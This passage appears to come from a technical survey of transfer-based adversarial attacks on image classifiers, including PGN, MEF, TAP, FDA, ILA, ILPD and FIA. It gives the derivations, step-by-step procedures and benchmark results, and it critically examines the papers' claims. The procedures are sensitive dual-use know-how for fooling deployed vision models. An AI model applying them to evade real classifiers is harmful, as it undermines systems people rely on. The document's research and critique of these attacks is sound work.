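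Spatial momentum averages gradients over positions within the image. It is based on the idea that neighbouring pixels also carry information about a stable direction, whereas MI-FGSM uses only each pixel value's own history. The attack averages the gradients of several slightly shifted or resized copies of the image, and can add the result to the usual running sum. With n copies it computes n gradients per step, so both its method and its amount of computation are closer to those of neighbourhood sampling than to those of momentum in Polyak's sense.

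*Boosting Adversarial Transferability by Achieving Flat Local Maxima* (Ge, Liu and colleagues, 2023) compared several of these attacks under the same conditions, with Inception-v3 as surrogate, ε = 16/255, ten steps and 1,000 images. The table gives success rates in percent. The last row is the paper's own attack, PGN, which averages over neighbouring points and penalises steepness around them.

| Attack | Gradients per step | Inception-v4 | Inception-ResNet-v2 | ResNet-101 |
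|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 1 | 51.0 | 45.8 | 49.0 |
| NI-FGSM | 1 | 61.4 | 59.6 | 57.2 |
| VMI-FGSM | 21 | 74.8 | 69.9 | 65.5 |
| EMI-FGSM | 11 | 80.7 | 77.1 | 72.4 |
| PGN | 40 | 90.6 | 89.5 | 81.2 |

All five attacks fooled the surrogate on every image, so the surrogate-based gap on Inception-v4 fell from 49.0 points with MI-FGSM to 9.4 with PGN. EMI-FGSM beat VMI-FGSM while computing about half as many gradients. Differences of a few points between papers mean little. On the same pair of models at the same budget, Wang, Lin and colleagues measured 44.5% for MI-FGSM and 72.7% for EMI-FGSM, while Ge and colleagues measured 51.0% and 80.7%. These comparisons also come from the attacks' inventors, and independent rankings can differ.

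### The flatness hypothesis

The idea behind PGN comes from research on training. A network trained to a flat minimum, where small changes to its weights barely raise the loss, often does better on new data than one trained to a sharp minimum. *Gradient Norm Aware Minimization Seeks First-Order Flatness and Improves Generalization* (2023) gives the most common measure, called zeroth-order flatness:

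R(θ) = max over θ′ within ρ of θ of [L(θ′) − L(θ)]

Here θ is the weights, L is the training loss and ρ is the radius of the neighbourhood. A small R means a flat minimum. The paper argues that this measure is not always enough to predict performance on new data, and proposes a first-order version based on the size of the gradient.

An attack changes the pixels instead of the weights and seeks a maximum of the loss instead of a minimum. If the victim's loss surface resembles the surrogate's but is slightly shifted, an image on a narrow peak of the surrogate's surface may lie on a slope or in a valley of the victim's, while an image in the middle of a broad plateau is probably on the plateau in both. In Ge and colleagues' version of the hypothesis, adversarial examples tend to transfer better when the maximum gradient in their neighbourhood is smaller.

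### PGN: penalising the gradient

PGN stands for "penalizing gradient norm". Its objective rewards a high loss and subtracts a penalty for the steepest point within a distance ζ:

maximise J(x\*) − λ · max over x′ within ζ of x\* of ‖∇J(x′)‖₂

An attack cannot search the whole neighbourhood at every step, so Ge and colleagues simplify the problem in stages.

1. They replace the steepest point with a random neighbour x′, and also measure the loss there. The objective becomes J(x′) − λ‖∇J(x′)‖₂.
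2. They differentiate it. With g = ∇J(x′) and H for the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives at x′, the gradient of ‖g‖₂ is H g / ‖g‖₂. The gradient of the objective is therefore g − λ H g / ‖g‖₂.
3. They write v = −g / ‖g‖₂ for the direction of steepest descent, which turns the expression into g + λ H v.
4. They avoid computing H, which would have 268,203 rows and as many columns. By a first-order Taylor expansion, ∇J(x′ + αv) ≈ g + α H v, so H v ≈ [∇J(x′ + αv) − g] / α.
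5. They substitute this into step 3 and set δ = λ/α:

dₜ ≈ (1 − δ) · ∇J(x′) + δ · ∇J(x′ + αv)

The penalty thus reduces to a weighted average of two gradients, one at the random neighbour and one a small step downhill from it. PGN computes this average for N = 20 neighbours, which takes 40 gradients per step, and uses the mean of the results to update MI-FGSM's running sum. PGN's pseudo-code normalises v by the L1 norm instead of the L2 norm, so the length of the downhill step depends on the implementation.

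Replacing the Hessian with an approximation reduces transfer only slightly. When Ge and colleagues added the penalty to I-FGSM, transfer from Inception-v3 to Inception-v4 rose from 27.8% to 39.2% with exact second derivatives and to 37.9% with the approximation. For 1,000 images, the exact version took 470 seconds and the approximation took 96. The exact version also used almost five times as much memory.

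Transfer peaked at δ = 0.5, a plain average of the two gradients. On undefended models, the best sampling distance was ζ = 3ε, three times the perturbation budget, or 48 brightness levels. The sampled "nearby" images can therefore be much noisier than any image the attack may submit.

### MEF: attacking the worst points nearby

RAP (2022) also looks for a plateau. An inner loop finds the point near the image where the loss is lowest, and the attack then raises the loss there. Ge and colleagues ran RAP with 400 outer steps and up to ten inner steps in each, which takes around 3,000 gradients per image. PGN uses 400 gradients and transferred better, with a success rate of 90.6% on Inception-v4 compared with RAP's 84.5%.

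Qiu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Boosting Adversarial Transferability with Low-Cost Optimization via Maximin Expected Flatness*, raise the worst small region instead of the worst point. Their attack, MEF, aims to

maximise over x\* the minimum, over centres c within γ of x\*, of the average of J(x′) over x′ within ξ of c

Each step goes as follows:

1. Draw 20 random points within γ = 2ε of the current image.
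2. Shift each point by ξ = 0.15ε per pixel value in a direction meant to lower the loss, using gradients stored from the previous step.
3. Compute one gradient at each shifted point, normalise the 20 gradients and average them.
4. Add the average to a running sum with μ = 0.5 and take a sign step.
5. Store the 20 gradients for the next step's shifts, combined with earlier ones through a second, inner momentum with a factor of 0.9.

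Reusing the gradients reduces the number of gradient computations to 20 per step, half of PGN's. It also makes the search for the worst region very rough, because each stored gradient was computed at a different random point from the one it shifts. In one place, the published pseudo-code adds the stored direction when it should subtract it to match the objective.

Qiu and colleagues tested MEF at ε = 16/255 on four surrogates, with seven undefended victims for each. PGN's average success rate was 88.2%. MEF averaged 89.9% with ten steps, using half as many gradient computations as PGN, and 94.8% with 20 steps, using the same number. The comparison at equal computation is biased towards MEF, because both attacks drew 20 samples per step but PGN needs two gradients per sample, so it had only half as many steps. In Ge and colleagues' own ablation, PGN gained little from more than 12 samples,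 so a fairer test would have given it fewer samples and more steps.

### How much comes from momentum

Momentum and sampling each bring a large gain when the attack has neither. Wang, Lin and colleagues found that momentum raised I-FGSM's success on Inception-v4 from 20.3% to 44.5%, and that sampling along a line then raised it to 72.7%. Momentum matters much less once the attack uses sampling. Qiu and colleagues found only "marginal gains" from MEF's outer momentum, the counterpart of the running sum in MI-FGSM, while the inner momentum, which steers the sampled points, added about 10 points. Averaging over 20 neighbours already steadies the gradient within each step, so the running sum probably helps less.

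PGN's ablations separate the effect of sampling from that of the flatness penalty. Ge and colleagues shortened the downhill step α to almost nothing while keeping the other settings, which also shrinks the penalty, since λ = δα. This leaves essentially MI-FGSM with averaging over 20 random neighbours. Success on Inception-v4 fell from 91.6% to between 85% and 87%, still far above the 51.0% of plain MI-FGSM, although Ge and colleagues describe this limit as a return to MI-FGSM. Sampling therefore contributes roughly 35 points and the penalty about five. Adding the penalty to MI-FGSM without random sampling gave a similarly small gain, from 50.8% to 56.4%.

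Qiu and colleagues' results support the same division. One of their baselines, FEM, maximises the average loss over the neighbourhood, without a penalty or a search for the worst region. The table shows their success rates in percent, averaged over the seven victims and the two surrogates of each family.

| Attack | ResNet surrogates | Inception surrogates |
|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 62.2 | 53.7 |
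| FEM | 90.8 | 81.6 |
| PGN | 89.9 | 86.4 |
| MEF, 10 steps | 92.6 | 87.3 |
| MEF, 20 steps | 96.5 | 93.1 |

Averaging over neighbours gains about 28 points over MI-FGSM with both ResNet and Inception surrogates. PGN's penalty adds about five more points on Inception surrogates and none on ResNet ones. The choice of settings matters at least as much, since another baseline, APP, maximises the same average loss as FEM but reaches only 87.1% and 73.9%.

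These experiments also weaken the idea that momentum works by keeping the direction steady. Qiu and colleagues ran four attacks for 100 steps from ResNet-50 and measured the cosine similarity between successive gradients. An attack named TPA had by far the steadiest gradients, with a similarity of 0.88, but transferred worst, fooling Inception-v3 on 60.5% of images in their main comparison. The similarities and fooling rates for the other attacks were 0.38 and 89.4% for FEM, 0.25 and 86.3% for PGN, and 0.10 and 70.2% for RAP.

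### Evidence for and against flatness

Ge and colleagues supported the hypothesis by adding a simple version of the penalty to two attacks, which raised average success on seven victim models by 5.3 points for I-FGSM and 7.2 for MI-FGSM. They also plotted the surrogate's loss around individual adversarial examples, and PGN's examples lay on broader plateaus than those of other attacks. The plots cover only a few images and two random directions in a space of 268,203 dimensions. Ge and colleagues chose three of the five images in one set because PGN transferred on them and the other attacks failed. The plots therefore illustrate the hypothesis but do not test whether flatter examples generally transfer better.

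Ge and colleagues acknowledged that they had no theory connecting flatness to transfer, and Qiu and colleagues tried to supply one. For an image x and a perturbation p, they bound the difference between the two models' losses:

|J_victim(x + p) − J_surrogate(x + p)| ≤ Σₙ (‖p‖ⁿ / n!) · [Rₙ(surrogate) + Cₙ + Rₙ(victim)]

The sum runs over n = 0, 1, 2 and so on, and the zeroth derivative is the loss itself. Rₙ is the average amount by which a model's n-th derivative changes within the neighbourhood of x. Cₙ is the average difference between the two models' n-th derivatives there. If both loss surfaces are flat and the models agree on average, a high loss on the surrogate implies a high loss on the victim.

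This is much weaker than Qiu and colleagues' conclusion that flatness on the surrogate is "both necessary and sufficient" for better transfer. The attacker controls only the surrogate's terms. If the models disagree strongly, Cₙ is large and the bound allows a large gap however flat the surrogate is. An upper bound cannot show that flatness is necessary either, because the gap may be small even when the bound is large. The theorem also measures flatness around the image before the perturbation, whereas MEF optimizes for flatness around the adversarial example.

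Qiu and colleagues then argue that flatness of the loss itself matters most, because ‖p‖ is far below 1 and the higher terms vanish. The largest change per pixel value is small, at 16/255 ≈ 0.06, but their definition of flatness uses L2 norms, and the L2 norm of such a perturbation can reach about 32 for an Inception-sized image. At that norm, the factors ‖p‖ⁿ/n! grow for the first thirty or so terms before they shrink.

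The analysis behind TPA (2024) reached the opposite conclusion, that flatness has little effect on transfer. Qiu and colleagues reject this conclusion because the analysis considered only first-order flatness, the average size of the gradient, and not higher orders. TPA's weak results in their comparison show that its objective does not work well there, but they do not settle whether flatness affects transfer.

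One experiment by Qiu and colleagues is hard to reconcile with the simple view that flatness drives transfer. They solved MEF's inner problem more accurately, taking one to four real gradient steps towards the lowest nearby loss. On that view, a more accurate search for the worst region should have helped, but stricter inner searches needed more steps and transferred less well. From ResNet-50 to Inception-v3, the stricter versions reached 84% to 90% success after 100 steps, while the rough version with reused gradients reached 90% to 98% within ten. Qiu and colleagues attribute this to an imbalance between the inner and outer problems, since the outer step must raise the loss in many regions at once. They may be right, but the experiment still shows that pursuing flatness harder can reduce transfer.

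Averaging gradients can also help when the inputs are not close to the adversarial example. Lin and colleagues combined NI-FGSM with copies of the image at full, half, quarter, eighth and sixteenth brightness, and averaged the five gradients. Success on Inception-v4 rose from 52.6% to 76.0%. A copy at one sixteenth of the brightness is far from the original in pixel values, so a flat region around the adversarial example does not obviously explain the gain. Lin and colleagues attribute it to each rescaling in effect creating another surrogate, as in an ensemble. Random noise of up to 48 brightness levels may work the same way. If so, PGN's large gain from sampling would come more from variety among the inputs than from flatness.

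Perturbation size is another confounder, as it was for momentum. Tao, Long and colleagues used the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the statistics of two sets of images in a network's feature space, to measure how visibly each attack changed the images. For attacks generated on ResNet-34 at ε = 8/255, the FID was 11.7 for I-FGSM, 30.3 for MI-FGSM, 40.5 for VMI-FGSM and 56.4 for PGN. Their success rates on Inception-v3 rose in the same order, from 20.6% to 36.8%, 48.4% and 59.5%. FID normally uses Inception-v3's features, so it partly reflects the disruption that fools this model. Even so, attacks with the same ε can change images by different amounts, so a convincing test of flatness would have to compare flat and sharp adversarial examples with perturbations of the same size.

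## Attacks that push intermediate features away from their clean values

Momentum and the search for flat maxima change how an attack climbs the surrogate's loss. Feature-level attacks change what it climbs. They split the network into two parts,

f(x) = g(h(x))

where the feature extractor h computes the feature map at some layer, and the classifier g turns that map into a label. The attacker chooses where to split, so h may be a single layer or nearly the whole network.

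The usual reason for targeting h is that different networks may compute similar features in their earlier layers, even where their decision boundaries differ. Noise that badly corrupts h(x) on the surrogate should then corrupt the victim's features too. *Enhancing Adversarial Example Transferability with an Intermediate Level Attack* (Huang, Katsman and colleagues, 2019) gives a second reason. The perturbation budget limits the change to the pixels but not to the features, so an attack can keep enlarging the feature change without making the noise more visible.

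The chain rule shows where these attacks differ from I-FGSM. The gradient with respect to the pixels is a product,

∇ₓJ = Dₕ(x\*)ᵀ · u

Here Dₕ is the matrix of derivatives of the features with respect to the pixels, and u is the direction in which the attack tries to move the features. In I-FGSM, u is the gradient of the loss with respect to the features, which depends on every detail of the surrogate's classifier g. Feature-level attacks keep Dₕ and choose u differently.

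### Distance alone: NRDM

The simplest choice is to move the features as far as possible in any direction. In *Task-generalizable Adversarial Attack based on Perceptual Metric*, Naseer (2018) introduced an attack known as NRDM, which seeks the greatest distortion in feature space:

maximise ‖h(x\*) − h(x)‖ within the budget

The objective needs no labels or task-specific loss, so Naseer tested the resulting images on object detectors and segmentation models as well as classifiers.

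Differentiating half the squared distance gives u = h(x\*) − h(x), so the attack pushes the features further in whatever direction they have already moved. At the clean image u is zero, so the attack needs random noise to start. The objective does not favour feature changes that affect the label.

### Many layers and smooth noise: TAP

TAP keeps the classification loss and adds two terms. Zhou, Hou and colleagues, in *Transferable Adversarial Perturbations*, maximise

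J(x\*, y) + λ · Σ_d ‖T(h_d(x\*)) − T(h_d(x))‖₂ + η · Σᵢ |(w ∗ (x\* − x))ᵢ|

The λ term adds up the feature distances over many layers d. The function T takes the square root of each activation's absolute value and restores its sign, which stops a few very large activations from dominating. The η term rewards smooth noise, using a filter w that replaces each perturbation value with the average over its 3 × 3 neighbourhood. If all nine values are +16, the average is 16, but if they alternate between +16 and −16 in a chequerboard, the average has a magnitude below 2. Zhou and colleagues argue that convolutional layers smooth out such fine patterns, so the noise is lost before it reaches the output.

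TAP's results depend heavily on the surrogate. With ε = 16 and Inception-v3 as surrogate, TAP reduced Inception-v4's accuracy to 22.1%, compared with 47.3% for MI-FGSM and 67.7% for I-FGSM. With Inception-ResNet-v2 as surrogate, TAP and MI-FGSM both reduced it to 33.2%. With VGG-16, I-FGSM reduced it to 24.5%, slightly lower than TAP's 28.1%.

Zhou and colleagues say the extra feature loss adds little on VGG-16 because the network has few layers, so its gradients are already large. In deeper networks, the gradient of the final loss can nearly vanish before it reaches the pixels, and a loss attached to an earlier layer avoids this. If they are right, part of TAP's advantage comes from easier optimisation on the surrogate and does not depend on features the models share.

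The comparison with I-FGSM and MI-FGSM also mixes two changes, one to the loss and one to the perturbation size. After its five steps, TAP keeps the sign of each pixel's change but sets its size to the full ε, which makes the perturbation about as large as the budget allows. (The published pseudo-code reverses the sign in this step.) The ablation is cleaner evidence because it changes only the loss. In it, the feature term greatly improved transfer from Inception-v3 to undefended networks. The smoothness term did slightly worse than I-FGSM on Inception-v4 and Inception-ResNet-v2 and helped mainly against adversarially trained models.

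### Suppressing the evidence: FDA

An image can fool a classifier while its features still describe the original object. *FDA* (Ganeshan, B.S. and Babu, 2019) showed this using feature inversion, which reconstructs an image from its feature map. The network misclassified PGD's adversarial examples, but their reconstructions looked much like those from the clean photographs.

FDA (feature disruptive attack) tries to remove this remaining information. At each layer it divides the activations into two groups according to the clean image. An activation counts as supporting the prediction if it exceeds the average over all channels at the same position. The attack then maximises, summed over the layers,

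log ‖activations that do not support the prediction‖₂ − log ‖activations that support it‖₂

This lowers the features that were present and raises those that were absent. The objective has a useful gradient at the clean image, unlike a pure distance. The test for whether a feature supports the predicted class is crude, because a feature with high activation may not contribute to that class. Later attacks replace this test with importance weights computed from gradients.

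In white-box tests at ε = 4, FDA fooled the large network PNASNet on 99.0% of images, while PGD fooled it on 92.6%. FDA's new labels were also less similar to the original labels than PGD's were. Before the attack, PNASNet had ranked FDA's new label 474th out of 1,000 on average, and PGD's 124th.

Ganeshan and colleagues also tested their attack on Show-and-Tell, an image-captioning system whose developers had fine-tuned an ImageNet-trained Inception-v3 for two million steps. They attacked only the original Inception-v3, at ε = 8. The system's score on CIDEr, which measures agreement with human captions, fell from 103.2 to 49.2 under MI-FGSM and to 4.9 under FDA, compared with 2.8 for an image of pure white noise. Corrupted features therefore carried over to a new task much better than a changed label did. However, the victim's feature extractor was derived from the surrogate's, so the two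 models shared h by construction, and the result is little evidence about unrelated networks.

### Following a baseline attack: ILA

The Intermediate Level Attack (ILA) keeps the aim of a large feature change but also specifies the direction. Huang and colleagues noticed that an ordinary adversarial example, though not ideal for transfer, transfers far better than random noise. Its effect on the features should therefore give a rough indication of the right direction. ILA has two stages:

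1. Run a baseline attack such as I-FGSM on the surrogate to get an image x_base.
2. Compute the guide, v = h(x_base) − h(x), at a chosen layer.
3. Start again from the clean image and maximise the projection of the new feature change onto the guide:

(h(x\*) − h(x)) · v

4. At each iteration, take a sign step along the gradient of this product and clip the image to the budget.

In terms of the chain rule, u = v at every step. The surrogate's classifier g affects the second stage only through the guide.

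For example, suppose the feature map has two values and the guide is v = (1, 0). Image A changes the features by (2, 0) and image B by (2.5, 1.2). ILA scores B higher because B's projection onto v is larger, 2.5 compared with 2, even though its change is less closely aligned with v (cosine similarity 0.90, compared with 1 for A).

Huang and colleagues' flexible variant, ILAF, scores size and direction separately:

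α · ‖h(x\*) − h(x)‖₂ / ‖v‖₂ + cos(h(x\*) − h(x), v)

In the example, A's ILAF score is 2α + 1 and B's is about 2.77α + 0.90, so A scores higher when α is below about 0.13 and B scores higher when it is above. A larger α gives more weight to magnitude relative to fidelity to the baseline's direction.

On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, ILAF improved transfer by only about one point over ILA. The best α differed from model to model, and finding it took substantial tuning. An attacker who cannot test on the victim model cannot do that tuning, so the plain projection is more practical.

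The projection itself helped much more. Huang and colleagues compared 20 steps of the baseline attack with ten baseline steps followed by ten ILA steps. With ResNet-18 as the surrogate and ε of about 4/255, I-FGSM reduced GoogLeNet's accuracy to 58.6%, while ILA reduced it to 35.8%. For SENet-18, the figures were 44.4% and 27.5%. ILA was weaker on the surrogate, leaving accuracy at 7.6%, compared with 3.3% for I-FGSM.

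### Learning the direction from every step

ILA uses only the last image from the baseline attack and throws away the rest. Li, Guo and Chen (2020), in *Yet Another Intermediate-Level Attack*, use all of them. At each baseline step t they record the feature change, hₜ − h₀, and the surrogate's loss, lₜ. They then fit a linear model that predicts the loss from the feature change:

minimise over w: Σₜ (w · (hₜ − h₀) − lₜ)² + λ‖w‖²

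The second stage maximises (h(x\*) − h(x)) · w, so the fitted weights w replace ILA's guide. Solving for w directly would mean inverting a matrix with one row for each value in the feature map, which may have many thousands. An algebraic identity makes it possible to invert a matrix with about one row per baseline step instead.

The regression turns out to matter little. Li, Guo and Chen got an average success rate of 79.55% on CIFAR-100 with the best λ and 79.38% with λ approaching infinity. In that limit, w points along

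Σₜ lₜ · (hₜ − h₀)

which is just a sum of the feature changes, each weighted by its loss. They used this version, with every feature change scaled to the same length, in their main experiments. With one feature change instead of many, the sum reduces to ILA's guide. The gain over ILA therefore seems to come from combining several directions and not from the fitted model.

ILA transferred best when the baseline attack guiding it stopped after about ten steps. Running the baseline longer made ILA transfer less well, even though the baseline's own images transferred better. Li, Guo and Chen conclude that the directions from early steps are less overfitted to the surrogate.

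They then compared the methods on ImageNet, using ResNet-50 as the surrogate, ten other networks as victims, and ε = 0.03 (about 8/255). The table shows average transfer success in percent, with a different baseline attack in each row.

| Baseline attack | Baseline alone | With ILA | With the regression version |
|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 25.3 | 56.5 | 60.4 |
| MI-FGSM | 34.9 | 54.4 | 57.5 |
| PGD | 29.0 | 57.6 | 60.8 |
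| TAP | 42.9 | 62.9 | 64.2 |

Success on the surrogate stayed above 99.8% throughout. With I-FGSM as the baseline, the surrogate-based gap therefore fell from 74.7 points to 43.5 with ILA and 39.5 with the regression version. At ε = 0.1, the two methods performed nearly the same, with average transfer of about 95%.

Momentum improved the baseline by almost ten points but made it slightly less effective as a source of direction for ILA. ILA takes only a direction from the baseline and then enlarges the feature change. If momentum helps largely by producing bigger perturbations, as Chen and colleagues' experiments suggested, ILA would provide that benefit without it. TAP remained the best baseline both alone and as a source of direction for ILA, so feature distance and a guided direction are at least partly complementary.

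### The fault in two-stage attacks

A two-stage attack first finds a direction, called the guide, and then looks for a feature change with a large component along it. As image B showed, that change can point away from the guide. *Improving Adversarial Transferability via Intermediate-level Perturbation Decay* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2023) measured how this affects the attack on CIFAR-10, using two VGG-19 networks with the same feature extractor h, one as surrogate and one as victim. ILA's feature change had a cosine similarity of roughly 0.90 with its guide. A smaller change that pointed exactly along the guide raised the victim's loss more. Among changes with similar projections onto the guide, those at a larger angle to it were less effective against the victim.

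Forcing the second stage to follow the guide would not solve the problem, because the first stage looks for a direction that raises the loss without checking whether the allowed pixel changes can push the features much further that way. *Exploring Transferable and Robust Adversarial Perturbation Generation* (2021) therefore updates the guide during the attack, while Li and colleagues merge the two stages into one.

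Their attack, intermediate-level perturbation decay (ILPD), shrinks the feature change by a factor γ before the classifier sees it:

maximise J(g(h(x) + (1/γ) · (h(x\*) − h(x))), y)

With γ = 10, the classifier receives the clean features plus one tenth of the change during the attack, so the attack has to raise the loss with only that tenth. The finished image produces the full change, which is ten times larger and points in the same direction. The full change does not necessarily raise the loss ten times as much, because g is not linear. With γ = 1, the attack is I-FGSM. Li and colleagues limited γ to between 2 and 10.

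Another explanation for ILPD's success is that its direction u is the classifier's gradient at features close to the clean ones, where the surrogate is not yet confidently wrong. In I-FGSM, the surrogate's errors soon grow larger than the victim's, and the two networks' gradients become less aligned. Li and colleagues tracked ten pairs of VGG-19 networks and found that the gradients stayed better aligned under ILPD, whose success rate was four points higher than I-FGSM's after 100 steps. ILA implicitly does something similar, because its guide is, to a first approximation, proportional to the classifier's gradient at the clean features.

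ILPD's results are also evidence against the idea that a larger feature change always transfers better. ILPD changed the features less than ILA did, but raised the victim model's loss to 4.54, compared with 4.08 for ILA. Li, Guo and Chen had attributed their method's advantage over ILA to a larger change at the chosen layer. A larger change helps when it is in a good direction, but its size alone is a poor measure of how well an attack transfers.

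On ImageNet at ε = 8/255, with ResNet-50 as surrogate and thirteen victims, the average success rates were as follows.

| Attack | Average over 13 victims | ViT-B |
|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 22.4 | 4.4 |
| MI-FGSM | 28.6 | 6.7 |
| DI²-FGSM | 46.9 | 12.8 |
| ILA++ | 47.0 | 13.8 |
| ILPD | 57.1 | 20.4 |

DI²-FGSM, which uses the ordinary loss but randomly transforms the image before computing each gradient, did as well as ILA++, a later version of the regression attack. Feature-level attacks therefore had no large advantage until ILPD. Combining ILPD with DI²-FGSM raised the average success rate to 63.2%. Even ILPD failed on about four fifths of the images against the vision transformer ViT-B.

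Li and colleagues tuned γ for their own attack but used the competitors' published settings, which favours ILPD. Their tests with other surrogates are more convincing because they fixed γ at 10 and the split after the second block, and used the best layer for each competitor. With ViT-B as surrogate, ILPD averaged 46.6% and ILA++ 29.8%. With Swin-B, another transformer, ILPD averaged 36.8% and ILA++ 13.2%.

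### Which layer to attack

ILA transfers best when it targets an intermediate layer. Huang and colleagues tested every major block of four networks on CIFAR-10. On ResNet-18, with an I-FGSM guide, the third of the four residual stages worked best against all three victim models. On DenseNet-121, the best layer was the transition after the third dense block, which is also late in the network but well before the output.

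They explain this by two opposing effects. The first is that the guide improves with depth. They estimated an ideal transfer direction from a perturbation that fooled all four networks, and the angle between it and the I-FGSM perturbation shrank from layer to layer. Using the perturbation that fooled all four networks as the guide helped ILA much more at early layers than at late ones.

The other effect concerns the classifier g, the part of the network after the split. ILA follows a straight direction in feature space, which works well when g is nearly linear. Close to the output, however, the surrogate's boundary becomes more linear than the boundary that different networks share, so the straight direction fits only the surrogate. To test this, Huang and colleagues inserted three linear layers before the end of ResNet-18. Transfer fell less sharply in the late layers when they put nonlinear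 activations between the new layers. This result fits the explanation, but it comes from a single altered network.

An attacker has to choose the layer without a victim to test on. Huang and colleagues propose a rule that uses only the surrogate:

1. Run ILA once for each candidate layer.
2. For each run, measure how much larger ILA's feature change is than the baseline's, at every layer of the network.
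3. Plot these ratios, and choose the latest target layer whose curve still has a peak.

A peak means that ILA changed the features at that layer much more than the baseline did, so there was still room to improve. The next table compares this choice of layer with the one that transferred best. It gives the average accuracy of the three victim networks after the attack, in percent, so lower values mean a stronger attack.

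| Surrogate | I-FGSM alone | ILA, layer chosen by the rule | ILA, best layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 49.6 | 30.3 | 30.3 |
| SENet-18 | 41.1 | 28.5 | 28.5 |
| DenseNet-121 | 45.3 | 27.1 | 27.1 |
| GoogLeNet | 53.5 | 31.9 | 30.9 |

The rule picked the best layer for nine of the twelve pairs, and its choice was at most 1.3 points worse than the best layer for the others. On GoogLeNet it picked a late module, while a much earlier pooling layer worked slightly better. Huang and colleagues derived the rule from the same networks, which makes this agreement weaker evidence for the rule. Li, Guo and Chen later used the rule in their own comparisons and found that ILA and the regression version worked best at the same layer.

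The choice of layer also depends on the baseline attack and the network. When the one-step FGSM supplied the guide, the rule picked the final layer of ResNet-18. When the Carlini–Wagner attack, another white-box method, supplied it, the layer the rule picked on GoogLeNet weakened the attack against DenseNet-121 by 7.3 points. On ImageNet, Huang and colleagues attacked Inception-v3 early in the network, at the last convolution before the first Inception module.

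An attacker who chose the layer by white-box success on the surrogate would go too deep for the best transfer. When ILA attacked ResNet-18's fourth stage, the model's own accuracy fell to 1.8%, compared with 7.6% for the third stage, which transferred best. On all four surrogates, the best layer for the white-box attack was deeper than the one the rule chose for transfer.

Choosing a bad layer usually reduces the gain in transferability but rarely eliminates it. In Huang and colleagues' test on ResNet-18, ILA beat I-FGSM at every intermediate layer. Li, Guo and Chen tried the first 13 layers of VGG-19 on CIFAR-100, and even the worst layer produced adversarial examples that transferred better than the baseline's.

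ILPD is even less sensitive to the choice of split point. With ResNet-50 as surrogate, each of the first eleven split points gave an average success rate above 53%, compared with 57.1% for the split used in the main experiment. ILA++ did much worse than ILPD at early splits. Splitting right after the first layer gave ILPD 53.1%, more than any competing attack achieved.

The argument from shared features does not easily explain that result, because the opening layer detects little more than edges and colours and is close to linear. If h were exactly linear, ILPD would simply compute the classifier's gradient at an image with one tenth of the noise, without using any learned representation. Li and colleagues also add random noise to the clean image at every step, which may bring some of the benefit of sampling nearby images. Much of ILPD's success at early splits therefore probably comes from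 taking gradients close to the clean image, where surrogate and victim still agree.

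## Attacks that target the features a decision depends on

Plain feature distance counts every change to a feature map equally. Some features support the correct class and others count against it, so an attack that only maximises distance can strengthen the correct class. It can also use up the allowed perturbation on features that barely affect the decision or that only the surrogate uses. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Feature Importance-aware Transferable Adversarial Attacks*, argue that networks learn these model-specific features because training reinforces any signal that improves accuracy, including imperceptible noise in the photographs. Their attack, FIA, estimates how strongly each feature supports the correct class, then lowers the sum of the features weighted by those estimates.

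### How FIA works

FIA computes its weights once, from the clean image, and then runs an ordinary iterative attack:

1. Make N copies of the image, usually 30, and black out random pixels in each. Each pixel has a 30% chance of being dropped.
2. For each copy, compute the gradient of the correct class's logit with respect to the feature map h. A positive entry means that raising this feature raises the score of the correct class.
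3. Add up the N gradients and scale the sum to an L2 norm of 1. The result, Δ, has one weight for every value in the feature map.
4. Starting from the clean image, minimise the weighted sum of the features within the budget, using MI-FGSM with μ = 1:

L(x\*) = Σⱼ Δⱼ · hⱼ(x\*)

The masks destroy fine detail but preserve the object's shape and general texture. Wang, Guo and colleagues expect gradients related to the object to be similar across the masked copies and add up, while gradients specific to the surrogate vary and partly cancel. The masks add 30 gradient computations per image, so a ten-step attack needs 40 in total.

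Suppose the layer has two features, with weights Δ = (0.6, −0.2) and clean values (2, 1). The example omits the scaling in step 3 because it doesn't affect the comparison. The clean image has a loss of 0.6 · 2 − 0.2 · 1 = 1.0. The table shows three possible changes to the features.

| New features | Distance from clean features | FIA loss |
|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 1) | 1.5 | 0.1 |
| (3.5, 1) | 1.5 | 1.9 |
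| (2, 2.5) | 1.5 | 0.7 |

A distance-based attack such as NRDM scores all three changes equally. FIA scores the change to (0.5, 1) highest because it removes most of the support for the correct class. Raising the second feature also reduces that support, but by less, because its weight is smaller. The change to (3.5, 1) adds support, which helps the network give the right answer.

The weights stay fixed during the attack, so minimising this loss is the same as maximising the projection of the feature change onto −Δ. FIA therefore uses the same objective as ILA's second stage but finds the direction differently.

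Averaging over masks removes gradients that vary from mask to mask, but these are not necessarily the ones specific to the surrogate. A feature that only the surrogate uses will keep its weight if its gradient is the same under every mask.

### FIA's results

Wang, Guo and colleagues tested FIA on 1,000 images from the NIPS 2017 competition, with ε = 16 and ten steps. The table gives the average transfer success rate in percent on six other undefended networks. All three feature-level attacks targeted the layer shown.

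| Surrogate | Layer | MI-FGSM | NRDM | FDA | FIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | Mixed_5b | 36.7 | 43.9 | 32.7 | 74.0 |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | Conv_4a | 46.6 | 57.0 | 53.4 | 73.7 |
| ResNet-152 | end of second block | 64.6 | 70.2 | 66.0 | 87.3 |
| VGG-16 | Conv3_3 | 84.4 | 74.2 | 78.8 | 96.0 |

FIA doubled MI-FGSM's success rate with Inception-v3 as surrogate, but gained only 12 points with VGG-16, where MI-FGSM already transferred well. On VGG-16, NRDM and FDA did worse than MI-FGSM. The choice of surrogate can matter more than the choice of attack. MI-FGSM on VGG-16 fooled ResNet-152 on 84.4% of images, while FIA on Inception-v3 fooled it on 64.9%. Wang, Guo and colleagues suggest that larger networks give the attack a larger space to search, with more local optima where it can get stuck.

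FIA narrows the surrogate-based gap partly because it succeeds less often on the surrogate itself. On Inception-ResNet-v2, the gap fell from 52.7 points with MI-FGSM to 15.5 with FIA. About ten points of that 37-point drop come from FIA's lower white-box success rate, which was 89.2%, compared with 99.3% for MI-FGSM.

An ablation compared three losses: the absolute feature change, the feature change weighted by the gradient of the unmasked image, and the feature change weighted by FIA's averaged gradient. Attacks using FIA's loss transferred much better than those using the other two in every case. The averaging therefore contributed a large part of the gain, since knowing the sign and size of each feature's influence on one image was not enough to match it.

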